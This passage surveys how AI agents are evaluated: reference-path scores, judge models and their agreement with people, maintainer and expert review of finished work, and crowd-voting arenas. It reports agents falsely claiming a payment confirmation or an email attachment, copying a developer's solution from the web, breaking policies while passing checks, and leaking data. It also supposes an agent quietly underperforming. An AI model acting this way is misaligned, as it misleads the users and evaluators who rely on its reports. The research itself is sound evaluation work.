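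A correct check also covers only what its designers decided to test, which is why Garcia's run passed despite the wrong departure time. Similarly, a project's maintainers might still reject code that passes every test. The score also doesn't reflect how much harm a failure does. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details online and fails.

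## Grading the whole trajectory: how well judges agree with people

Garcia's run passed because the outcome check covered only the final database and the required text. To catch an error such as the wrong departure time, an evaluator has to grade the trajectory. The evaluator can compare the agent's actions with a reference path, a list of correct actions written in advance, or give the record to a judge model, which answers questions about what the agent did. Some judges can also use tools to inspect the files, databases or websites the agent worked on.

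### Comparing a run with a reference path

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) pairs 5,670 requests in areas such as travel and finance with reference paths of three to more than ten tool calls. The exact match score is 1 if the agent called the same tools as the reference path, in the same order where one call depends on another, and 0 otherwise. The inclusion score is the share of the reference tools that the agent called. Neither score covers the arguments of each call, such as the flight number. A third score compares those with the reference.

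Suppose a customer gives a reservation number and asks for the cheapest flight tomorrow. The reference path is to find the customer's profile, open the reservation, search for flights and change the booking.

| What the agent did | Right result? | Exact match | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the reference path | Yes | 1 | 100% |
| Opened the reservation directly, searched, changed the booking | Yes | 0 | 75% |
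| Searched first, then did the other three steps | Yes | 0 | 100% |
| Followed the reference path, then cancelled another of the customer's trips | No | 0 | 100% |
| Followed the reference path but booked the wrong flight | No | 1 | 100% |

The agent in the second row skipped an unnecessary lookup and lost points on both scores for it. Its inclusion score is even lower than that of the agent that cancelled the wrong trip.

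On indirectly worded requests, GPT-5 mini matched the reference tools only 15.5% of the time but gave the right final answer 38% of the time, so it reached the right answer by another route on at least 22.5% of these requests. Some of those routes were probably valid. In other cases the model may have known the answer without using the right tools, a possibility He and colleagues mention.

He and colleagues reduced the problem by removing tools that duplicated other tools, but someone evaluating an existing system usually can't do that. In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found several valid paths for requests in a benchmark that supplies only one path per request, and they point out that writing down every valid path would be too expensive.

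A program can also check an agent's path without a reference path to compare it with. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) replay an agent's tool calls in order and check whether each was possible at that moment, meaning that the tool existed, the arguments had the right form, and the records it relied on were available. Any workable route passes. In one test on 200 tasks, GPT-5.4, following an unchecked plan, reached the goal in 94% of runs, but only 47% of runs had no invalid calls, so at least half of its successful runs included an invalid call.

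Many such errors are harmless, like the misspelled user ID in Garcia's run. A valid call can still break the airline's policy, and a program that checks only whether calls are possible cannot detect whether the agent gave the customer a wrong departure time.

### Judges with a rubric, and judges with tools

A judge model can compare what the agent wrote with what the agent had read. The evaluator writes a rubric, which is a list of questions, and gives it to the judge with the task and the trajectory. The judge answers each question, usually with a reason, and a program combines the answers into a score.

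The wording of the judge's questions matters. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. Each task had its own yes-or-no criteria, written to be as factual as possible. For example, "No API keys were disclosed in any email" is easier to judge than a criterion about sensitive information in general. The judge could also answer "not applicable", because an agent that never sends an email cannot leak anything in one, and counting that as safe behaviour would reward the agent for failing.

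Kim and colleagues' method, TRACE, has the judge work through the run with a list of evidence. After every tool call, the system adds the tool, the input and the result to the list. The judge then checks whether the agent's reasoning at the next step follows from the evidence so far, and counts the step as a hallucination if it does not. Once the agent has answered, the judge picks out the results that were needed to reach the answer:

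efficiency = results needed / all results collected

If an agent collected five results but needed only four of them, it scores 80%. When a tool failed during the run, the judge also checks whether the agent tried a sensible alternative.

These definitions can be harsh. A correct fact that the model remembers from training counts as a hallucination because it is not on the list. A search that finds nothing may count as waste, even though the agent could not have known the result in advance.

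A judge that only reads the record of a run may not see what the agent produced. If an agent edited a presentation, for example, the trajectory may list its clicks without showing the edited slides. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeats the agent's recorded actions on a fresh computer or database to restore the state it left behind. The judge can then open the file or query the database before giving a verdict. For questions about the web, it can run its own searches to check the agent's claims.

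### Agreement, precision and recall

Before relying on a judge, an evaluator has to compare its verdicts with people's. Suppose people have established that 60 of 100 runs succeeded. A judge passes 55 runs, and 50 of those are real successes. Its precision, the share of its passes that are right, is 50/55, or 91%. Its recall, the share of real successes that it passes, is 50/60, or 83%. It also correctly fails 35 runs, so it agrees with the people on 85 of the 100. A common summary is the F1 score:

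F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which is 87% here. Precision and recall also show how the judge distorts the success rate, because

true success rate = judge's pass rate × precision / recall

In the example, 55% × 0.91/0.83 gives 60%. When precision and recall are equal, the judge's errors cancel out in the average, but it still grades some individual runs wrongly.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù and colleagues, 2025), an early study of this kind, had experts mark more than 1,300 web-browsing runs for success, unintended side effects and needless repetition, then tested 12 judges on the same runs. Judges given a simpler version of the record could agree with the experts more than earlier, more elaborate judges did. The rule-based checks that many web benchmarks use rejected many runs that the experts had marked successful. This low recall made some agents look worse than they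 were.

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared LLM judges with human labels for agents that operate smartphones. Nine graduate students labelled 931 runs, with two to four students per run, and discussed disagreements until they agreed on a label. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with up to 48 screenshots from the run, matched the final label 90.9% of the time.

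Two students agreed with each other 88.4% of the time before discussion. If students made independent errors at equal rates, each would have been right about 94% of the time, so the 88.4% figure does not show that the judge is better than a student.

The choice of judge model often mattered more than the method. One method's accuracy ranged from 80.1% to 90.6% depending on the model, while a simple prompt did about as well as far more elaborate methods. Wang and colleagues examined the hardest cases for two of the models and found that one mostly marked good runs as failures, while the other mostly passed bad runs. Changing the judge model can therefore raise or lower an agent's success rate even if the agent stays the same. Judges with higher accuracy or F1 also ranked agents more correctly. Judges with higher precision did not, which makes sense because a judge can achieve high precision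 by passing only the most obvious successes.

Shi and colleagues measured how much tools help judges on 516 runs. DeepSeek-V3.2's F1 rose from 64.5% to 77.3% when it could inspect the environment, and GPT-5 mini's rose from 59.0% to 72.4%. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on presentations but less than 2 on one kind of database task. Tools did not always make up for a weaker model, since GPT-5 mini with tools still scored below Gemini 3 Pro without them (75.1%).

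A judge can get a fairly high F1 without distinguishing successes from failures. If half the runs succeed, a judge that passes every run has an F1 of 67%, more than GPT-5 scored without tools (61%). For 27 of the 516 runs, the labels came from a majority vote of six language models, including GPT-5, so matching those labels does not show agreement with people.

Kim and colleagues tested TRACE on flaws they had planted in correct trajectories. The evidence list raised GPT-4.1's accuracy at spotting unnecessary steps from 81.5% to 94.2%, but its accuracy on hallucinations only from 94.4% to 95.4%. Planting flaws is an easy way to get labels that are certain to be correct, but real agents' mistakes may be harder to spot. Also, if most steps are sound, a judge can be accurate on most steps and still miss many flaws.

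Agreement was highest in the Singapore–Korea test, where people checked a tenth of the runs. The judge and the human agreed on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. About four fifths of the criteria in Korea's runs were met, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have agreed about 80% of the time. Small error rates also add up over a whole run. Singapore's three disagreements out of 408 criteria reduced agreement on whole runs to 91.7%. Korea's 18 disagreements could have affected up to half of the 36 runs in its sample.

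A judge can also agree with the wrong standard. For cases with no reference path, He and colleagues had Claude 4 rate how well each path would solve the request. On simple requests, its average rating was 10.1 times the exact match rate for each of the ten models they tested. They take this as evidence that the judge is a good substitute for exact match. But a judge that follows exact match so closely must give very little credit to alternative paths, and crediting them is a large part of the reason to use a judge.

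### Right result, wrong procedure

Cao and colleagues call it a corrupt success when an agent passes the outcome check but breaks a rule or misinforms the customer on the way. Counting the runs that their judge, GPT-5, flagged for this as failures changes how the three models they tested compare on τ-bench's retail tasks:

| | Success rate | Success without violations | pass^4 | pass^4 without violations |
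|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |

Mistral goes from 7 points ahead of Kimi to 11 points behind. The models also made different kinds of errors. In the airline runs, 78% of Kimi's violations involved misstating or breaking the policy. Mistral often invented flight details or miscalculated refunds. GPT-5 sometimes promised to do something once the customer had confirmed, then never called the tool.

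These figures depend on the judge. People checked a random sample of 150 of its individual findings and confirmed 89.3%. They agreed more often with its flags on whole runs, probably because one correct finding is enough for a successful run to count as corrupt.

The Singapore–Korea test covered one kind of violation, careless handling of data. The agents did ordinary office tasks, such as welcoming a new employee, answering a question about a delivery or writing a public help page, with no attacker involved. The files they needed also contained passwords, health information or internal notes. Each institute built its own version of the 12 tasks and ran each one ten times with each of three unnamed models. A fourth model played the user and acted as judge.

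Across both institutes, agents met every criterion for doing the task correctly in 387 runs. In 198 of those runs (51%), they did not meet every criterion for handling data safely. In the delivery task, a pushy customer demands the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must not reveal. In Singapore's runs of this task, two models did everything required in all 20 attempts but handled the data fully safely in none.

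Baek and colleagues designed the tasks to contain such traps, so 51% is not an estimate for ordinary office work. The problem can be avoided, since the third model met every safety criterion in all 60 of its runs on Singapore's six tasks at the Singapore institute.

The results also depended on who ran the test. On those six tasks, this model was fully correct and fully safe in 58% of runs in Singapore and 35% in Korea. The institutes had agreed on the tasks and criteria but used different tools and scaffolds.

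Programs can check compliance with some procedures without a judge. *MANTRA* (2026) generates these checks from written procedures, such as one that detects when an agent changes a record too early. None of the six models tested on its 285 tasks had a very high compliance rate.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Developers repairing an agent need to know where a run failed. Several datasets test whether judges can locate failures by asking them to find a step that people have marked. One of the first, Who&When (2025), contains failures by teams of agents. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong models identified the exact step in few of the runs in Who&When or its successor, LongRCA.

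Judges do better when they only have to name a step close to the failure. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that Huawei uses on its own agent platform. With GPT-5 mini as the model, the judge came within one step of 66% of the human-marked failures in one set of runs and 79% in another, and within three steps of 83% and 82%. These percentages leave out the few runs where the judge found no fault. They also somewhat overstate its accuracy, because it may name several steps and wrong guesses do not lower its score. Every run in the test had failed, so the results do not show how often the judge would find fault with a good run.

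Shen and colleagues asked whether the marked steps are where the agent really lost its chance of success. They used a coding agent that solved some SWE-bench Verified tasks on some attempts and not others. For each of 47 failed runs, they restored the computer to its state after a given step and let the agent continue from there many times with fresh random choices. The share of continuations that succeed estimates V_t, the agent's chance of success after step t. The loss at step t is

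loss at step t = V_(t−1) − V_t

Suppose an agent solves a task in 60% of runs. In one failed run, its chance of success is 50% after step 10 but 10% after step 11. Step 11 accounts for 40 of the 60 percentage points lost over the run, so it is the decisive step. Measuring these chances took an average of 331 continuations per failed run.

Four judge models then read the same runs and named the first mistake in each, which gave 188 answers:

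| Where the answer fell | Number |
|---|---|
| Before the decisive step | 67 |
| On the decisive step | 7 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 |
| After the point of no return | 43 |
| No mistake found | 26 |

The point of no return is the step from which Shen and colleagues could be 95% confident that the chance of success was below 15%. They also measured the loss directly at 95 of the steps that judges had named, and found no loss at 64 of them. A human annotator who read 30 of the runs did little better, naming the decisive step in two of those runs.

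The judges and the annotator may still have been right about the mistakes. They had to find the first mistake, which need not be the one that most reduced the chance of success. The measure also compares the agent with its own usual behavior. If an agent misreads the same file on almost every attempt, its chance of success is already low beforehand, so the misreading causes almost no loss. With 16 continuations on each side of a step, random variation alone could give a measured loss a standard deviation of up to 18 points, enough to hide a small loss. About two thirds of the judges' labels came from runs with no dominant step to find, meaning that no single step accounted for half of the loss.

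The difference still matters to anyone using the labels. Restarting the agent at a point chosen from the measurements would have raised its expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the point a judge labeled would have lowered it by 3 to 8 points.

In the same experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged a mistake in 46 of the 47 failed runs, but also in 8 of 10 successful ones. The agent succeeded in 68% of its runs overall, so at these rates the judge would flag about 31 of the 32 failures in 100 runs and about 54 of the 68 successes. Its recall for failures would be 98% and its precision 37%. OpenAI's older model o3 would have a recall of 72% and a precision of 53%. Ten successful runs are too few for a reliable estimate, and some of the steps flagged in them may have been real mistakes that the agent later corrected.

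It is easier to tell from a path whether the run succeeded. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, ran three models 50 times each on tasks they sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They converted every action and result into numbers that represent its meaning, then trained simple classifiers on about 33 runs of a task to predict the outcomes of the others. The best of these classifiers scored a successful run above a failed one 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing.

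Successful and failed runs of the same task therefore tend to follow recognisably different paths. But the classifier uses the whole run, including late signs of failure, so its accuracy does not show whether the outcome was settled early or which step settled it. The classifier also needs runs of the same task with known outcomes, which an operator with a new request would not have.

### Long records, false accounts and self-preference

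The runs in one of Phan and colleagues' datasets averaged about 83,000 characters, and the longest had 361,000. Their system cuts each record to 50,000 characters before the judge reads it. It does this by replacing repeated text with a short reference, shortening long tool results, and keeping more of the steps that contain warnings or errors. The judge located failures better than an existing system that used several model calls per run, at about a sixth of the cost. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show whether shortening the records helped.

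A judge can agree with people less often when it sees too few screenshots or too many. In Wang and colleagues' test on smartphone runs, GPT-5 mini agreed with people 83.8% of the time when it saw only the final screenshot and 90.8% when it saw 48. Agreement fell to 86.7% with 192 smaller screenshots that had the same total number of pixels as the 48.

An agent's own account of a run can mislead a judge. In the Singapore–Korea test, one agent clicked a payment button and, without looking at the next page, wrote that it could see a message confirming the payment. It then put two flights in the user's calendar, using reservation details that had never appeared on its screen. The judge usually caught false claims like this because it could compare them with the tool calls. When an agent wrote in an email that the employee handbook was attached, the judge noted that the tool call had no attachment.

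The judge was too generous in another case. An agent had to summarise a list of software issues without revealing the sensitive data in them, but it read only the titles. The judge praised this as an effective way to protect the data, whereas the human reviewer said the agent's ability to remove sensitive data had not been tested.

Evaluators can withhold the agent's reasoning from the judge as a precaution. Gill and colleagues found that the reasoning added nothing to their predictions of success, and it improved GPT-5 mini's judgments of smartphone runs only slightly. But checking for signs of deliberate cheating may still require the reasoning.

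Some problems would be hard to see in a single trajectory. If an agent quietly put less effort into one kind of task, each weak result could look like an honest failure, and an evaluator might see the pattern only by comparing matched tasks.

Earlier studies of chatbots found that judge models tend to favour their own outputs. In He and colleagues' test, Claude 4 rated its own paths, but the ratio of its rating to its exact match rate was the same as for every other model, so the test shows no sign of favouritism. A second judge also doesn't always give an independent opinion. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer for 52 of 57 runs, while any two judges from different model generations agreed on at most 21.

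It is still unclear whether GPT-5 favored itself when judging corrupt successes, because it judged its own runs and found the fewest violations in them. People confirmed the violations it flagged at about the same rate for all three models, so it does not seem to have wrongly flagged many violations by the other two, but it could have missed more of its own. To find out, people would have to read runs that GPT-5 had cleared, without knowing which model produced them, and count the violations it had missed.

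## Expert review of finished work

Code that passes every test may still be too hard to read or maintain, and outside programming there is often no test. Some evaluators therefore ask experts in the field whether they would accept an agent's finished work, or whether they prefer it to a professional's.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 describes a small first attempt at expert review. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours each on average. It passed the developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's researchers then read 15 of its solutions, including four that had passed, and found none ready to use. All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need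 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original task took.

Those reviewers did not work on the projects, and they knew that an agent had written the code. In March 2026 METR published a larger study that dealt with both problems. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's problems, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted.

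METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each change, although they may have recognised some of the human ones or guessed from the style. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for corrections, as they would in their normal work. METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents.

All but 31 of the AI changes had passed the benchmark's tests. When calculating acceptance rates, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that had failed. This could be unfair to the agents, since some of the tests are flawed. However, the 31 failed changes covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found a wrongly rejected solution to only one of them.

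The maintainers accepted just 68% of the human-written changes, even though every one of them was already part of a project. An agent whose work was exactly as good as the original developers' would therefore score about 68%, not 100%. METR allows for this by dividing:

adjusted acceptance rate = acceptance rate of AI changes / acceptance rate of human changes

If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's changes, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. The automatic tests pass all the human changes, so the adjustment leaves their scores as they were. On average, the models scored 34.9 points higher on the tests than with the maintainers before the adjustment, and 24.2 points higher after it. Those two gaps imply roughly the following averages:

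| | Automatic tests | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| AI changes accepted | 58% | 23% |
| Human changes accepted | 100% | 68% |
| AI rate divided by human rate | 58% | 33% |

METR concludes that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for the baseline.

The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margin of error for the gap does not include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 points with a baseline of 81%, so the maintainers are stricter than the tests in either case. How much stricter also depends on the project or the reviewer. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, but a single maintainer reviewed all the pytest changes and may have been harder to please.

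The maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to acceptance on average, which suggests that much of their disagreement with the original decisions to accept these changes was about finishing touches. METR therefore tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to acceptance. Under this standard, the agents still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

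### Reasons for rejection and the trend

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not solve the problem or contained bugs, and others solved it but broke something else. Better tests could in principle have caught both kinds of failure. The remaining changes were rejected for code quality, for example because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. These flaws don't affect what the program does now, so behavioural tests can't detect them, but they make the code harder to change later.

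The reasons for rejection also show progress that isn't visible in the acceptance rate. Maintainers accepted barely more of Claude Opus 4's changes than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of Opus 4's failures were only about quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 passed the tests almost as often as Sonnet 4.5 (61 changes against 63) but was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

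It is much less certain whether the gap is widening. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. A commenter on the forum post *Are LLMs not getting better* objects that the five models are a mix of flagship and mid-sized ones, which obscures any trend.

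METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes according to the tests and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. Neither figure is precise because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but METR is confident that the tests give much longer horizons than the maintainers' judgments do.

These results do not show that agents cannot write acceptable code, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer normally revises a change after the first review. METR expects better instructions to solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR does not appear to have repeated the study with the much stronger models released since.

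The nearest substitute for expert review is FrontierCode, a benchmark from the software company Cognition. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and defined what they would accept, spending over 40 hours on each task. Tests, rubrics and other automatic checks then apply their criteria, so no maintainer has to read each new solution. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the score averages five runs and that a run scores zero if it fails any essential criterion.

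In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed scores of about 53% for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 on the main set of 100 tasks. The score gives partial credit, so it does not mean that maintainers would accept 53% of the models' changes. The tasks are also harder than those in METR's study, so comparing the two sets of results cannot show how far agents have improved.

### Comparing agents with professionals

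GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, extends expert review to other kinds of office work. To choose its occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total pay, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors.

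Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into tasks. Each task consists of a request, any files needed to carry it out, and the professional's finished product, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a video. Other experts reviewed every task, five times on average. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published results use 220 of them, five per occupation.

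To grade a model, an expert in the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more pieces of work without being told who or what made them. The blinding is imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models used many em dashes. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison takes over an hour, so grading one model takes about a year of full-time work.

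In the first round, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The look of its work seems to have helped, since experts particularly liked its layout and formatting, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude beat the professional 48% of the time on slide presentations but only 14% of the time on plain text, where GPT-5 did so 22% of the time. The formats come from different occupations, so appearance may not explain the whole difference between slides and text.

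Scores rose quickly after that. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The announcement does not specify whether experts or an automatic grader made the comparisons. Experts had judged GPT-5.2's work a few months earlier, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 to boost professional productivity and agentic work*.

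These appear to be the latest published results against professionals. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed a different measure, GDPval-AA, which rates models against one another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that the launch of GPT-6 Astra left out GDPval altogether.

A win rate does not show whether the losing work was usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to review GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. The experts most often called it acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, for example by giving a patient the wrong diagnosis. In another 23% of cases, they disagreed with the first expert and preferred GPT-5's version.

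Checking the work also uses up much of the time that an agent saves. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who lets the model try once, reviews the result and does the whole task personally if it is not good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R the review time, w the chance that the result is good enough and H the time the professional needs to do the task alone. For GPT-5 they used its 39% win rate as w. The professional needed 404 minutes on average, the review took 109, and the model took about 4.5. This adds up to 360 minutes, so GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than the professional but made the whole process only 1.12 times faster. If 85% of results were good enough and the other times stayed the same, the process would be about 2.3 times faster. The calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

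GDPval's prompts are also clearer than many real requests. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. As in METR's study, nobody gave the models feedback or let them revise.

### How often experts agree

Two experts who judged the same GDPval products agreed 71% of the time. An automatic grader trained by OpenAI agreed with an expert 66% of the time. The grader looks nearly as good as a person, but this is partly because the experts' disagreements limit how well anything can agree with them.

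Suppose that one of two products really is better, there are no ties, and each expert independently picks the better one with probability q. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

which gives a q of about 82%. By the same reasoning, the automatic grader would pick the better product about 75% of the time. A majority vote of three experts would pick it about 92% of the time, so the grader is a weaker substitute for a panel than for one person. OpenAI itself recommends human experts where possible.

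Such errors also pull win rates towards 50%. A model whose work was really better on 30% of tasks would win about 37% of comparisons. Averaging individual votes from more graders would not remove this effect, but taking a majority vote on each product would reduce it. Some disagreements are not errors, because two lawyers can want different things from the same contract. In that case, no number of votes will establish which draft is better.

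GDPval's results for individual occupations are also unreliable, because each occupation has only five tasks. Doing better on one more task raises a model's score for that occupation by 20 percentage points.

### One expert and 31 website designs

*LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) tested agents on long business tasks with no single right answer. In one part, agents turn a designer's drawings into a working website. In the other, they make teaching videos and presentations from a collection of sources. The agents were Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, each running its own company's models.

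For 31 of the website designs, one expert compared pairs of finished sites 135 times without knowing which agent had built them. Codex and Claude Code did about equally well, and both beat Gemini CLI. The expert also rated the winning sites from 1 to 5, where 5 means ready for use and 4 means a short period of engineering work is still needed. Only 60% of the winners scored 4 or 5, which counted as a pass, so a site can win a comparison just because the other one is worse.

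LH-Bench's "human baseline" breaks down the expert's ratings by design, but agents built all the websites. The rated sites always passed on five designs, never passed on four, and had mixed results on the other 22. Because the baseline covers only winning sites, the pass rate for everything the agents built was probably below 60%. The baseline also doesn't measure how often a human developer's site would have passed, whereas METR's 47 human-written changes provide that measure for code.

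Gupta and Chandwani compared the expert's opinions with those of judge models using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On individual websites, the expert and the judge model had a kappa of only 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Both still ranked Gemini CLI last overall. With only one expert, it is impossible to know how much of the disagreement came from the judge and how much from that person's taste.

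Results were similar for the teaching material. Across 275 comparisons, human experts and a judge model both ranked Claude Code first, but they agreed on the outcome of only 52% of them. The experts rated Codex and Gemini CLI equally, while the judge preferred Gemini CLI. Gupta and Chandwani suspect that the judge gave too much weight to polished production and too little to accurate content.

Experts can also write the grading criteria instead of grading every run, as they did for FrontierCode. When three judge models graded the agents' working methods on the website tasks, their average agreement with one another was 0.46 with criteria written by a language model and 0.60 with criteria written by experts. The experts' version had four criteria instead of eight and tied each score to something visible in the trajectory, so the improvement may come from the format as much as from the expertise.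 The judges' scores agreed less with the human expert's (0.06), but the expert had seen only the finished websites, while the judges were grading how the agents had built them.

An expert who sees only the product can miss serious problems in how the agent made it. In METR's 2025 study, several agents found the original developer's solution on the web. METR discovered this by checking the runs and excluded the affected ones. A maintainer who read only the submitted code could have accepted a copied solution as the agent's own work. Reading the trajectory as well would help, but each review would take longer and cost even more.

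## Crowd voting between agents

In GDPval, an expert needs more than an hour for each comparison. Another approach is to let large numbers of ordinary users choose between agents. This approach was first used with language models that only answer questions. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website that shows a visitor two models' answers to the same prompt, side by side. The visitor votes for A, B, a tie, or "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote.

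Chiang and colleagues had more than 240,000 votes and found that the crowd agreed well with expert raters. A company called Arena now runs the site. By June 2026 it had collected more than 10 million votes, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026).

### From votes to ratings

A simple count of wins would favour agents that happened to meet weak opponents. Arenas therefore usually fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a strength β and assumes that

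P(A beats B) = e^β_A / (e^β_A + e^β_B)

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. If voters can declare a tie, it typically counts as half a win for each side. The arena then converts the strengths to ratings S, on a scale where

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

For example, *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rates Claude Opus 5 at 1,858 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,725 for data analysis. For this 133-point gap, the formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−133/400)), so voters should prefer Opus 5 in about 68% of direct comparisons. A 50-point lead corresponds to 57% and a 400-point lead to 91%. Only the gaps are meaningful, because adding 100 points to every rating wouldn't change any prediction. A high rating therefore doesn't show that users were satisfied, because the best of 12 poor agents would still rank first.

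The model also predicts results between agents that have never been compared directly. If A beats B twice as often as it loses, and B beats C three times as often as it loses, A should beat C six times as often as it loses, or in 86% of comparisons. This is how ratings account for the strength of opponents. In DSArena, MiMo V2.5 Pro won 38.1% of its comparisons and GPT-5.6 Luna won 38.9%, but MiMo is rated 11 points higher because it faced stronger opponents.

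An arena estimates the uncertainty by resampling the votes and refitting the model each time, much as METR resamples tasks and runs. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is 73 to 196 points, which corresponds to a win rate between 60% and 76%.

Small leads take many votes to establish. Showing that one agent is better than another takes about 380 direct comparisons if its true lead is 50 points, and about 2,400 if the lead is 20 points. These figures assume no ties and the usual error rates of 5% for false positives and 20% for false negatives. Votes comparing either agent with other agents also help, but each adds less information about that pair.

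### Agents that operate a computer

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to agents that use a desktop computer. A user chooses Windows or Ubuntu, opens some files or websites, and writes a task. Two unnamed agents then attempt it at the same time on identical virtual computers. The user watches recordings of both, picks the better one or declares a tie, and marks whether each agent completed the task correctly.

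The researchers collected 3,418 votes and kept 2,201, from 1,058 users. They removed duplicate tasks, idle chat, tasks that required an account or a payment, and runs with technical faults. They also dropped any agent that users marked correct in less than 10% of its first 100 votes. To check consistency, they had three people label the same 100 recordings. Agreement on preferences was 0.72 by Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like Cohen's kappa.

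The 12 agents ranked differently in crowd voting than on fixed benchmarks. The table compares five of them. The benchmark columns give each agent's rank among these five, or among four where Claude Sonnet 4 has no result.

| | Rating from votes | OSWorld | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,167 | 1 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,140 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1,092 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
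| OpenAI Operator | 1,064 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,023 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Voters put Claude 3.7 Sonnet ahead of UI-TARS-1.5, which had beaten it on all three benchmarks. CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as click, came fifth. Users marked only 41.8% of its runs correct, although its reported score on a corrected version of OSWorld had been a record 60.1%.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. A language model classified 1,000 of the users' tasks and found only 207 similar to OSWorld's. The users' requests averaged about 17 words and often left out details. UI-TARS-1.5 also did better on the tasks that resembled OSWorld. The reversals are good evidence that OSWorld's ranking does not hold for these users' requests, but they do not show that people and automatic checks would disagree about the same run.

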